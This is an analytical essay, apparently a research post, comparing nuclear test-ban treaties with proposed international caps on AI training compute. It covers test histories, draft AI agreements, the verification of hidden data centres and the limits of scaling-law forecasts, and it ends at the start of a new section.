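The table uses the Arms Control Association's tally, which counts joint tests with the United States as British.

| Country | Declared tests | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | October 1990 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 |
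| India | 3 | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 |
| South Africa, Israel | None | |

India and Pakistan each claim six tests. The tally gives lower figures because it counts simultaneous explosions as one test, as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty does.

The zeros for South Africa and Israel are uncertain. In 1979 an American satellite detected a flash in the southern hemisphere. The Arms Control Association says there is strong evidence that this was a nuclear test, probably by Israel with South African help, but no government has officially confirmed it.

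### Why old tests make new simulations more trustworthy

Even the United States never tested a weapon in every condition it might meet. According to the National Academy of Sciences, designers used computer models to estimate what would happen between and beyond the conditions they had tested. Predicting between two tests is safer, because designers can use the results on either side to catch a bad prediction, and they have no such check beyond the range they tested. The more tests a country has done, the more of the designs it might want fall between ones it has already exploded.

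The raw counts exaggerate the American advantage, though. Suppose, for illustration, that designs differ in three characteristics and that a country spreads its N tests evenly over the possible combinations. It can then try about N^(1/3) values of each characteristic, so a thousand tests cover ten values and 45 cover between three and four. The United States ran 23 times as many tests as China, but the gaps between the values it could try are only about 2.8 times narrower. Real tests were not spread so evenly, but the example shows why each extra test tends to add less than the one before. Kulacki (2025), in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, calls this a law of diminishing returns.

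Old test records can also become more useful as tools improve, but a country with three tests has very few records to reinterpret. The French atomic energy commission (CEA, 2025) says that reinterpreting past tests, along with faster computers and better experiments, makes its simulations more predictive. It expects this to widen the range of possible designs.

### The last French and Chinese tests

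France suspended testing in 1992. In June 1995 its new president, Jacques Chirac, announced eight more tests in the South Pacific to give scientists the data they needed to replace explosions with simulations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France to Resume Nuclear Weapons Tests* (1995). In The Independent's *Another View; France's last few tests*, the French ambassador wrote that the 1992 halt had come "a little too early" for France to collect all this data, while other nuclear powers had already moved to simulation. He said France could give up testing for good after this series.

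CEA's *La signature du TICE par la France* (2026) gives the same reason, and says France considered the series indispensable. But the series had purposes besides simulation. The ambassador wrote that France did not want to improve the performance of its existing deterrent, yet Mian reports that the series included a test of the TN75, a submarine warhead that France was still using in 2016. Designers also used the series to validate the robust design behind France's later warheads.

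France stopped in January 1996 after six of its eight planned tests. It may have had the data it needed, or decided that the last two were not worth the international protests. In either case, all eight tests were not strictly necessary for technical reasons.

France also dropped its earlier request for an exception for small tests. In June 1996 Chirac told the Geneva conference that anything short of a ban on all nuclear explosions seemed unreasonable to him. By then France had finished its own last tests, which made a total ban easier to support.

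China had been preparing for a ban for longer. NDU Press (2015), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, reports that Chinese weapon scientists warned their leaders in 1986 that the superpowers might agree to stop testing, and proposed speeding up China's tests to complete its warhead designs. The test counts suggest that this happened. China carried out 7 tests in the nine years from 1981 to 1989 and 11 in the seven years from 1990 to 1996, about twice as many per year.

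In October 1994 a senior Chinese official said China had made "a political decision" not to test after signing the treaty (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Kulacki, an outside specialist, says China's existing warheads were too large and heavy for the road-mobile missile that later became the backbone of its force, and its designers needed more time to perfect a smaller one. Christopher Bellamy, a British defence correspondent, described a similar aim for the tests in 1995. France wanted its last tests to support simulation, whereas China, by these accounts, mainly wanted a finished warhead.

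### Borrowing another country's experience

Britain has declared as many tests as China, but it was in a much stronger position. All of its underground tests, more than half of its total, were joint explosions with the United States. This dependence meant that the American halt in 1992 ended British testing too, but Britain still relies on American help with the non-nuclear parts of its next warhead.

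A short test record therefore matters less to a country with an experienced ally. It is hard to say how much less, because governments keep the details of nuclear cooperation secret. Countries can also pass on knowledge illicitly. The National Academy of Sciences warned that a newcomer might need fewer tests to master a compact weapon if it obtained designs or computer codes from elsewhere.

### What a country can build without testing

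In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences judged that a technically competent country could develop simple nuclear weapons without testing and have reasonable confidence in them, though they would be heavy for their yield and use nuclear material inefficiently. But the National Research Council concluded in 2012 that a newcomer could have no confidence in a modern thermonuclear weapon without tests of several kilotons, which would probably be detected.

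South Africa finished its first weapon in 1979 and its sixth in 1989, then dismantled them all. Its designers relied on calculations and on experiments with no nuclear yield, so a test ban would not have stopped them. South Africa is weaker evidence that untested weapons are reliable, because nobody ever exploded one of its bombs.

The main obstacle to building a simple nuclear weapon is getting the nuclear material, but that explains only part of why so few countries have the bomb. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risks, argues in Asterisk that most countries capable of building one weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it. The test bans probably played a small part in stopping countries from building a first bomb, compared with alliances, controls on nuclear exports and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

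Pakistan went further than South Africa without a test. By Mian's account, it began work on a deliverable bomb in 1988, and in 1995 its air force determined that a fighter could drop it. Pakistan apparently had enough confidence in the untested bomb to treat it as ready for use, although Garwin wrote in 1997 that "real organizations of real people" would not have much confidence in a stockpile of untested weapons that were harder to build than the Hiroshima type. Pakistan tested in May 1998, about two weeks after India did, and Mian thinks it might never have tested if India had not.

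Pakistan has since announced cruise missiles and short-range battlefield weapons that can carry nuclear warheads. Mian takes this as a sign that Pakistan trusts designs that may differ considerably from those it exploded. But a government that wants to deter its neighbour has reason to sound confident, so these announcements are weak evidence that the warheads would work.

India's case shows how hard it is to prove that an advanced weapon works with very few tests. India announced that one of its explosions on 11 May 1998 was a thermonuclear device. Some foreign seismologists estimated a lower yield than India claimed, and in 2009 K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped to prepare the tests, said publicly that the device had fallen short. India's atomic energy officials rejected this. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences wrote that India could use further tests to perfect thermonuclear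 weapons. A country with a long test record could compare a disputed result with many others, but India has no other thermonuclear test, so doubts about the 1998 result also apply to any simulation tuned to it.

### Does a ban freeze the order of leaders?

Chinese weapon scientists have long complained that test bans hold back newcomers more than established nuclear states. In June 1993 NRDC, an American environmental group, sent a delegation to meet Chinese nuclear weapons experts in Beijing. The Chinese experts pointed to the "enormous disparity" in the number of tests and said the United States and Russia should stop first. In 2002 Kulacki heard a scientist who had played a key role in China's tests tell colleagues that the superpowers had wanted the treaty to lock in their advantage.

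The complaint that the bans held back newcomers more is largely justified for warhead design. The National Research Council thought that established nuclear powers could probably modify their weapons within the range of designs they had tested, but that Russia and China were unlikely to deploy new types outside that range without several more tests. American designers have also stayed close to what they have tested, but they have tested far more, so they have a wider range to work within.

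Secret tests would probably not change this order. The National Research Council cites the 2002 finding that countries with little testing experience would struggle to hide a significant explosion. Small hidden tests would not help them master weapons more advanced than those they could build without testing. The IEER newsletter seems to disagree, claiming that a newcomer could learn most of what it needs from explosions of a few hundred tons. Both can be right if the newcomer would probably be caught.

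A test ban does not stop arsenals from growing. China is adding about 100 nuclear weapons a year, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Necessity of Testing Our Nuclear Weapons*, which uses this growth to argue for American tests. But a country can build more warheads of a tested design without new explosions.

China has also caught up with or passed the United States in computing, according to the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, cited in the Deccan Herald's *Just the threat of US nuclear testing is bad enough*. If he is right, better computers no longer add to the American lead, and more of the remaining lead comes from old test data. Kulacki thinks both countries may now be able to develop reliable new designs without testing, though this is unproven for designs that differ greatly from tested ones.

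North Korea simply ignored the ban, so the order is frozen only among countries that comply.

### Who would gain from new tests?

If a test ban protects the leading nuclear states, ending it should help the less advanced ones most. The National Academy of Sciences thought so in 2002. It thought China might use new tests to make its warheads smaller and lighter, and India and Pakistan might use them to perfect much more powerful weapons. But it had difficulty seeing how new tests would let Russia significantly increase the threat it already posed.

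In the earlier rough illustration, another 45 tests would narrow the gaps in China's record by about a fifth, and those in the American record by little more than 1 per cent. China would gain far more, but it would still be a long way behind the United States.

One country's tests would also probably set off others. Acton (2025), in *Trump Has an Out on Nuclear Testing. He Should Take It*, expects that Russia, China and North Korea would probably follow a full-scale American test, that India would almost inevitably follow China, and that Pakistan would follow India. Many people who argue that China would gain the most from renewed testing oppose testing anyway, so they have an interest in making that argument. But the Chinese scientists who objected to stopping tests in the 1990s had the opposite interest, and they also believed that their country had more to learn.

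The US government is more worried about rivals that test in secret. According to Weitz's *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, Thomas DiNanno told senators in March 2026 that holding back while China and Russia tested in secret "creates intolerable disadvantage". Acton argues that extremely small tests probably wouldn't help either country make more effective weapons. That is less reassuring if China has prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, as DiNanno alleges. Even then, American tests would not undo anything China had learned, and they would give it an excuse to test openly at full scale.

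### A cap that begins after the largest runs

A compute cap that took effect after a few companies had done the largest training runs would favour those companies in a similar way. They would know how their methods behaved at sizes that nobody else could legally reach, and could check predictions from small runs against those results, while latecomers would have to extrapolate from runs below the cap. The size of this advantage would depend on how often predictions from small runs are wrong about large ones.

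The leaders would then have a selfish reason to support the cap, since lifting it would help their competitors most. The followers would have a reason to delay it. France and China carried out 13 tests between them from 1993 to 1996, after the United States and Russia had stopped, and only then signed the treaty. Countries or companies that are behind in AI might also insist on finishing their largest runs first, which would raise the level of capability everyone reached before the cap began. The leaders could offer to share their results instead, as the United States has shared some of its nuclear experience with Britain, but that would spread the knowledge a cap might be meant to contain.

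## How is a cap on AI training like a test ban, and how does it differ?

A cap on AI training most resembles the 150-kiloton limit of 1974, because it sets a maximum size for experiments and leaves smaller ones legal. While it held, a cap would probably hinder AI developers more than a test ban hindered weapon designers, because a large model requires a large training run. But it would lose its effect faster. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation, existing models would remain useful, and a forbidden training run is much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

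### Two draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. Developers of systems above 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as outside audits. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would outlaw some existing models. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, took more than ten times the limit by later estimates. Member countries would review the limit at least once a year, and Miotti and Wasil assume they will need to lower it as methods improve.

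The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a much more detailed proposal in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than people at all mental tasks until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto changes. Its main limits are these:

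| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of a model from before the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only at declared, monitored sites |

The limits on chips and on training are meant to work together. Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, 16 of them perform about 10²² operations (FLOP) in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model, but breaking the ban would be impractical.

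Developers could start a run in the middle range only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors had approved it in writing, and could use only methods on an approved list. The related draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more lenient. Its Article IV lets a developer go ahead if the international agency hasn't replied within 30 days.

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be well below what leading developers already use to train their models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They chose a low limit because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

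Other proposals set the limit much higher. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed of running a model at 10²⁰ operations per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals whose training caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The limits that American officials discussed before the 1974 treaty varied much less, from 50 to 150 kilotons. Weapon designers knew from experience what they could learn from a test of a given size, but AI researchers have no comparable guide to where the danger starts.

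MIRI cites the 1974 test ban treaty to show that governments can agree on a numerical cap. It cites the 1963 treaty, which left out underground tests because they were hard to detect, as a precedent for starting with what governments can verify. An AI agreement might first cover data centres with more than 100,000 chips, then those with more than 10,000, and so on.

Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows an agreement is possible, not that it will work. The history of the test bans supports that caution. Both limits were mild, and the exemption for underground tests let laboratories keep developing new warheads for decades. A cap that began with the largest data centres could likewise encourage developers to move to smaller ones.

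### Why MIRI would restrict research as well

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that a limit on training computation "will not pause AI development", even if the limit is lower than what developers commonly use. Better algorithms and training data would keep improving the models. Finke does not demonstrate this, since his paper is about how such an agreement should end, but estimates of algorithmic progress support him. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

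At the threefold rate, developers held to 10²⁴ FLOP would need a little over six years to match what 10²⁷ FLOP achieves today. At the sixtyfold rate, they would need about 20 months. Both calculations assume that progress would be as fast under a cap as without one. That is doubtful, because researchers made those gains while free to carry out large runs.

MIRI's draft therefore restricts research that would weaken the cap, including work on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. An international body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research, but research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. *Article VIII*, the version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, is broader and also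 covers any approach to AI other than machine learning.

No test ban restricted research in this way, and American presidents promised to fund more of it at their laboratories. Better theory may let a designer skip a test, but testing a modern weapon still requires just as large an explosion, so the bans could work without limiting research.

The closest nuclear precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about making nuclear weapons secret by default in the United States, even if a private citizen works it out. The law limited who could share such knowledge, but the government's own laboratories kept producing it. Courts have never fully tested the law. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

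The most practical objection to a research ban is that nobody could verify it. Scher and colleagues reply that few people can do this work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. But Barnett, who helped write the MIRI proposal, admits that researchers might move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and that a state could refuse to let inspectors into secret programmes. Tracking people would also achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed it up much, but models have improved a great deal since.

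The exemption for specific uses is also hard to define. A technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general-purpose one, so the exemption could either allow most of what the rule is meant to prevent or allow very little. Some opponents of a pause expect safety research to stall if researchers have no newer models to study.

Critics also fear that enforcement would require oppressive surveillance. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments could abuse their enforcement powers. They answer that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a much greater threat to freedom. That answer will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely soon, and it doesn't show that the restrictions would work.

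MIRI is probably right that a cap meant to last for decades needs limits on research. Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would need them. But the history of test bans offers almost no evidence that governments could enforce such limits.

### The experiment makes the product

A country can build a nuclear weapon without testing it, as South Africa did, but an AI developer has no model until a training run produces one. A cap is more effective in this respect, because it prevents the new model from existing, while a test ban makes designers less sure that a new weapon works.

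But violating a training cap is also more serious. After one undetected nuclear test, a government would have some data but would still have to manufacture the weapon, whereas one undetected training run would give a developer a finished model that it could copy at almost no cost. Barnett says a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, so inspectors could never be sure that a government had deleted every copy. The test bans have survived North Korea's six tests, but a single violation might defeat a cap meant to prevent a catastrophically dangerous model.

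A country could also abandon a cap quickly. The US government has allowed itself two to three years to prepare a nuclear test. Under MIRI's plan, thousands of AI chips would still be running permitted models in monitored data centres, and a government that left the agreement could use them for training almost at once. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to keep the benefits of existing AI. MIRI's *Summary* would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and the others could use that time to make sure the departing country did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Finke recommends only four months, so that members could leave in time if an outsider began to catch up.

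### What small runs and old models can still do

The research that stayed legal under the 1996 treaty is useful mainly for maintaining warheads. Under a cap, people could keep using existing AI models and training small ones for work such as drug discovery. This would make a cap easier to accept than a ban on all AI training, but also riskier.

Scher and Thiergart call a limit on large training runs imprecise in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They expect much of the danger to come from training existing models further or from running them. An old AI model can write code for the next model and produce text to train it on, whereas an old warhead in storage doesn't help anyone design a better one. Developers can also get better answers from some models without more training by letting them compute for longer on each question.

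Aguirre tries to close some of these gaps with his counting rules. The total for a model includes the computation that went into any existing model it was further trained from, and a small model trained on a large one's output also counts the large model's computation. These rules are sensible but hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to know a model's whole history, not just which chips trained it last. MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training is easier to check, though it allows some improvement to every existing model.

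A cap would be less effective than a test ban because of what existing models can do. The later it began, the less effective it would be, because stronger models would already exist. If one of them could do AI research on its own, governments would have to monitor everyone able to run it.

### A limit that has to keep falling

In 1995 the JASON scientists could list how useful a nuclear test of each size would be, and their list is still broadly valid because the physics hasn't changed. A similar list for AI training runs would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about sevenfold. That equals roughly two years of ordinary progress, and the next such jump might come with little warning.

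The 150-kiloton limit stayed the same from 1976 until the Soviet Union and the United States stopped testing. An AI cap would have to fall, perhaps by two thirds every year, to have a constant effect. Each cut would outlaw training that had been legal the day before, so governments would have to repeat a difficult negotiation each time. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless the United States and China both agree.

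The clusters that governments need to find would also shrink. If a dangerous model took 10,000 chips to train when the agreement began, and the requirement fell threefold each year, 16 chips would be enough after about six years. This is probably the greatest weakness of a cap compared with a test ban. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn a better method.

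### Companies instead of government laboratories

Governments could win over the weapons laboratories by funding other work, but AI companies have their own customers and investors, and would lose far more from a cap than the laboratories lost from a test ban. They would therefore have a strong reason to lobby against a cap, which makes it harder to agree on, and to look for ways to improve their models without exceeding it, which probably makes it less effective.

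But private ownership helps with enforcement. A test ban depends on governments keeping their own promises, whereas a cap on companies can be enforced as law by the country where they operate. Governments are also used to inspecting private businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Government data centres would be harder to inspect, because armies and intelligence agencies would not want foreign inspectors in them.

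The American deal with its weapons laboratories would be a poor model for an agreement that also restricted research, because it paid scientists to keep working on weapons by other means. Scher and colleagues point to a better model, the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet weapon scientists employed on peaceful projects so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. AI researchers might cost much more to win over, since companies compete for them.

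### Finding a forbidden training run

Distant seismometers can record a nuclear explosion, but a training run sends out no such signal. Inspectors would have to find the data center and then work out what its chips were doing.

At a known site, the second task looks manageable. Inspectors can measure power use and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared job and check that the result matches. They can also require slow connections between chips, because current training methods need much faster connections than running a finished model does. As a last resort, they can have the site switched off.

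New chips are also fairly easy to track because only a few companies supply them and the equipment to make them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential manufacturing machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the memory.

The main difficulty is finding chips that somebody has already bought and hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Much of the rest may also be traceable, but perhaps a million chips would remain unaccounted for. Smaller sites are harder to tell from other buildings. The table combines their findings with rough training times, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

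| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
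| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |

One attempt to identify data centres from satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 chips are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. They can't rule out that even a site ten times that size could go undetected if it were deliberately concealed. They acknowledge that their evidence is thin, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

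A low cap on AI training would be much harder to police than a high one. A single container of chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in four months, while exceeding a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would take 100,000 chips. Low limits on nuclear tests were also harder to verify. But experienced designers learned very little from the smallest tests, whereas a hidden run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a usable model.

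A training run may last weeks, so authorities who discover it early can stop it before the model is finished, whereas a nuclear explosion is over before anyone can respond. Miotti's draft would have governments practise stopping runs.

Developers might also split a run among many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, an amount MIRI would allow only with approval. The review cites the internet policy scholar Milton Mueller, who argues that AI is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control of nearly all computing. His argument is too strong for today's largest training runs, which still depend on big clusters of specialized chips.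 But the review warns that large runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving, which may make his argument more convincing.

Mauricio Baker is more optimistic in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), where he concludes that with the right preparation, the main problems of verifying limits on AI hardware would be ones that nuclear arms control has managed. But he was considering industrial-scale training, so his conclusion applies best to a high cap. Violations of a cap as low as MIRI's are much harder to detect reliably than nuclear explosions of any military value.

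### Critics of the nuclear analogy

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that the differences between nuclear weapons and AI matter more than the similarities. Nuclear power stations can run without the steps needed to make a bomb, but the same AI system might help one person design a drug and another make a nerve agent. Private companies also dominate AI development, producing 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 while governments produced two. Klyman and Piliero would put more effort into rules on how countries use AI and into risk assessments before companies release new systems, though they accept that governments can restrict who has enough chips to train the most advanced models.

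Much of their case concerns efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which is a different task from limiting tests. Test-ban negotiators also faced a technology with peaceful uses, and they applied the same limits to nuclear excavation as to weapon tests. They could do so because excavation had never become very useful. Applying the same limits to peaceful uses of AI would mean giving up far more benefits.

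Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that many acknowledge the same differences as the critics, including the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of monitoring software. But she argues that researchers can still learn from the comparison where it fails, because it is useful to know that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a reasonable argument for studying test bans, but it doesn't justify copying them.

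Several of the works Hatz reviewed also point out that AI has caused no shared alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima. The difference is even greater for test bans, because nuclear tests themselves did visible harm, and fear of fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty. A training run produces no fallout, so supporters of a cap have to persuade governments with forecasts of what a future model might do.

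## Can small AI experiments replace large ones?

Small experiments are enough to discover many new AI training methods and to predict how a familiar method will perform in a larger run. They are poor at predicting which of two methods will work better at a much larger size, and they can miss a method that helps only at that size. How far a compute cap would slow AI research depends on how much progress comes from such methods. One study estimated that they account for 88 per cent of past gains, but it extrapolated from very small models.

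### Forecasting a large run

Developers can afford only a few of the largest training runs, so they try to predict the results from smaller ones. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, describes a "scaling-focused framework" for choosing how to train its models. The main tool is the scaling law, a curve that researchers fit to the results of small runs. It usually predicts the loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next token of text. A common form is:

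loss = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers train models of several sizes and fit the other five numbers to the results. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

Such forecasts can be very accurate. The Marin team, which develops language models in the open, recorded a forecast of the final loss before a training run of 10²³ FLOP. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast took 1/300 of the run's compute and came within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss.

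Most developers should expect larger errors. A team that compared scaling laws found that the best achievable error is about 4 per cent, MIT News reported, because runs that differ only in their random starting numbers end at slightly different losses. The team thought that predictions with errors of up to 20 per cent could still help with decisions.

A 4 per cent error in the forecast loss matters little when planning a budget, but it is too large for choosing a method. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss cannot fall below 1.9, that it is currently 2.5, and that ten times more compute removes a fifth of the difference. A method that halves the compute needed would then lower the loss by only about 1.6 per cent, so a forecast that could be 4 per cent off would not show whether the method still works in the large run.

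Developers also want to know what a model will be able to do, which is harder to predict than its loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted test scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger than those used to fit the predictions, with an average error below three percentage points. But averages hide a lot of variation between tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that performance on some tasks improves steadily with scale, while on others it levels off or gets worse.

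### Moving settings from small models to large ones

A developer also has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Trying many values on a model with trillions of parameters would cost too much, as *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) explains. Developers therefore find the best values on a small model and convert them for the large one.

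One set of conversion rules, called μP, adjusts a network's settings to its width so that the best learning rate stays almost the same as the network gets wider. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes researchers who tuned a model of 40 million parameters and used the settings to train one of 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the large run.

The rules don't guarantee the right training length or the right number of examples to process before each adjustment. They can also fail when a network gets deeper as well as wider. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), researchers chose a learning rate on a small image model and used μP to convert it for larger ones. The converted rate worked well on wider models but much less well on one with many more layers.

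### Where small experiments mislead

One of the most influential scaling laws led developers to train several early language models on too little text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from small runs that developers should spend extra compute mainly on larger models and much less on extra data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after one of their models. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that matter mostly in small models, such as which parameters to count.

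Lourie, Cho and colleagues argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that small runs mislead mainly because researchers don't tune them enough. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model of 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law, but when they tried 256, the law was accurate. Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 8 per cent of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million.

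Even a well-tuned scaling law becomes unreliable for runs much larger than those it was fitted to. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows how the effect of an error in the exponent grows with scale. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the predicted gap between the loss and its floor is off by about 2 per cent for a run 10 times larger, but by 15 per cent for one a million times larger. The floor is uncertain too. Lourie and colleagues got very different floors when they fitted the same kind of law to different samples of runs.

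A transformer repeatedly rescales the numbers passing through it to keep them in a steady range. The researchers tested their approach on whether it should do this before or after each processing step, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Their experiments used about as much compute as a handful of training runs at a billion parameters and favoured rescaling before each step, which is now standard. But when they let each design have its own floor, meaning the lowest error it could reach at any scale, the extrapolated curves showed that rescaling after each step would eventually do better as models grew. They had to use judgment to choose between these results, and they already knew which design the field had adopted.

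A method's advantage may also shrink with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. The best alternatives to the standard optimiser helped less as models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters they were only 1.1 times as fast.

Small experiments are weakest for research on training data. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities only if they learned from the same data, so loss is a poor way to compare two datasets. This could be a serious gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

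Scaling laws, like the computer codes that weapons physicists check against old explosions, are most reliable close to past results. The codes calculate what happens inside a device, whereas a scaling law only extends a curve fitted to earlier training runs. Extending the curve often works because loss tends to fall smoothly as runs grow, while weapon designers learn almost nothing about a weapon's full performance from a nuclear test below a certain yield. AI developers under a cap could also keep checking their forecasts with new runs up to the limit. Above it, they would have only results from before the cap, as weapon designers have only old test results.

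### How much compute did past discoveries take?

To see what a cap would have prevented, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training on general text. Developers had used all of them in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, or in earlier models on which these were based. For each innovation, Barnett went back to the original paper and added up the FLOP for every model the researchers had trained, including those they trained only for comparison. He also worked out the combined speed of their chips. Some of his estimates are:

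| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP used in experiments | Hardware speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into common word pieces | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | Network design for processing text | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers in the network in a steady range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up part of the transformer's calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
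| ZeRO | Divides training among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

A quarter of the innovations took almost no FLOP to develop. Most of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers didn't need to train a whole model to check the result. But some needed a lot of hardware, such as ZeRO, which used the equivalent of about 50 H100 chips.

About half of the 36 innovations would have fitted within the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. Both limits are much tighter than a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per run. Training GPT-2 took on the order of 10²¹ FLOP, and Barnett applied that limit to all the experiments in a paper combined, not just the largest run. He concluded that a cap alone was unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

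Barnett's totals leave out a lot of the compute that developers used, including failed experiments, which papers seldom report, and the much larger runs in which researchers often confirm later that a method still works. The omissions could be large, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90 per cent for experiments. Barnett also had no data on methods that companies keep secret, and he did not study later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

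However, most of these researchers were not trying to save compute. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so the compute they used is a poor measure of how much they needed.

The compute used to develop new methods is also growing. It rose about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP in total and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps around those levels might slow progress. But part of the growth is probably due to researchers having more compute, and they might manage with less.

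### Gains that grow with the size of the run

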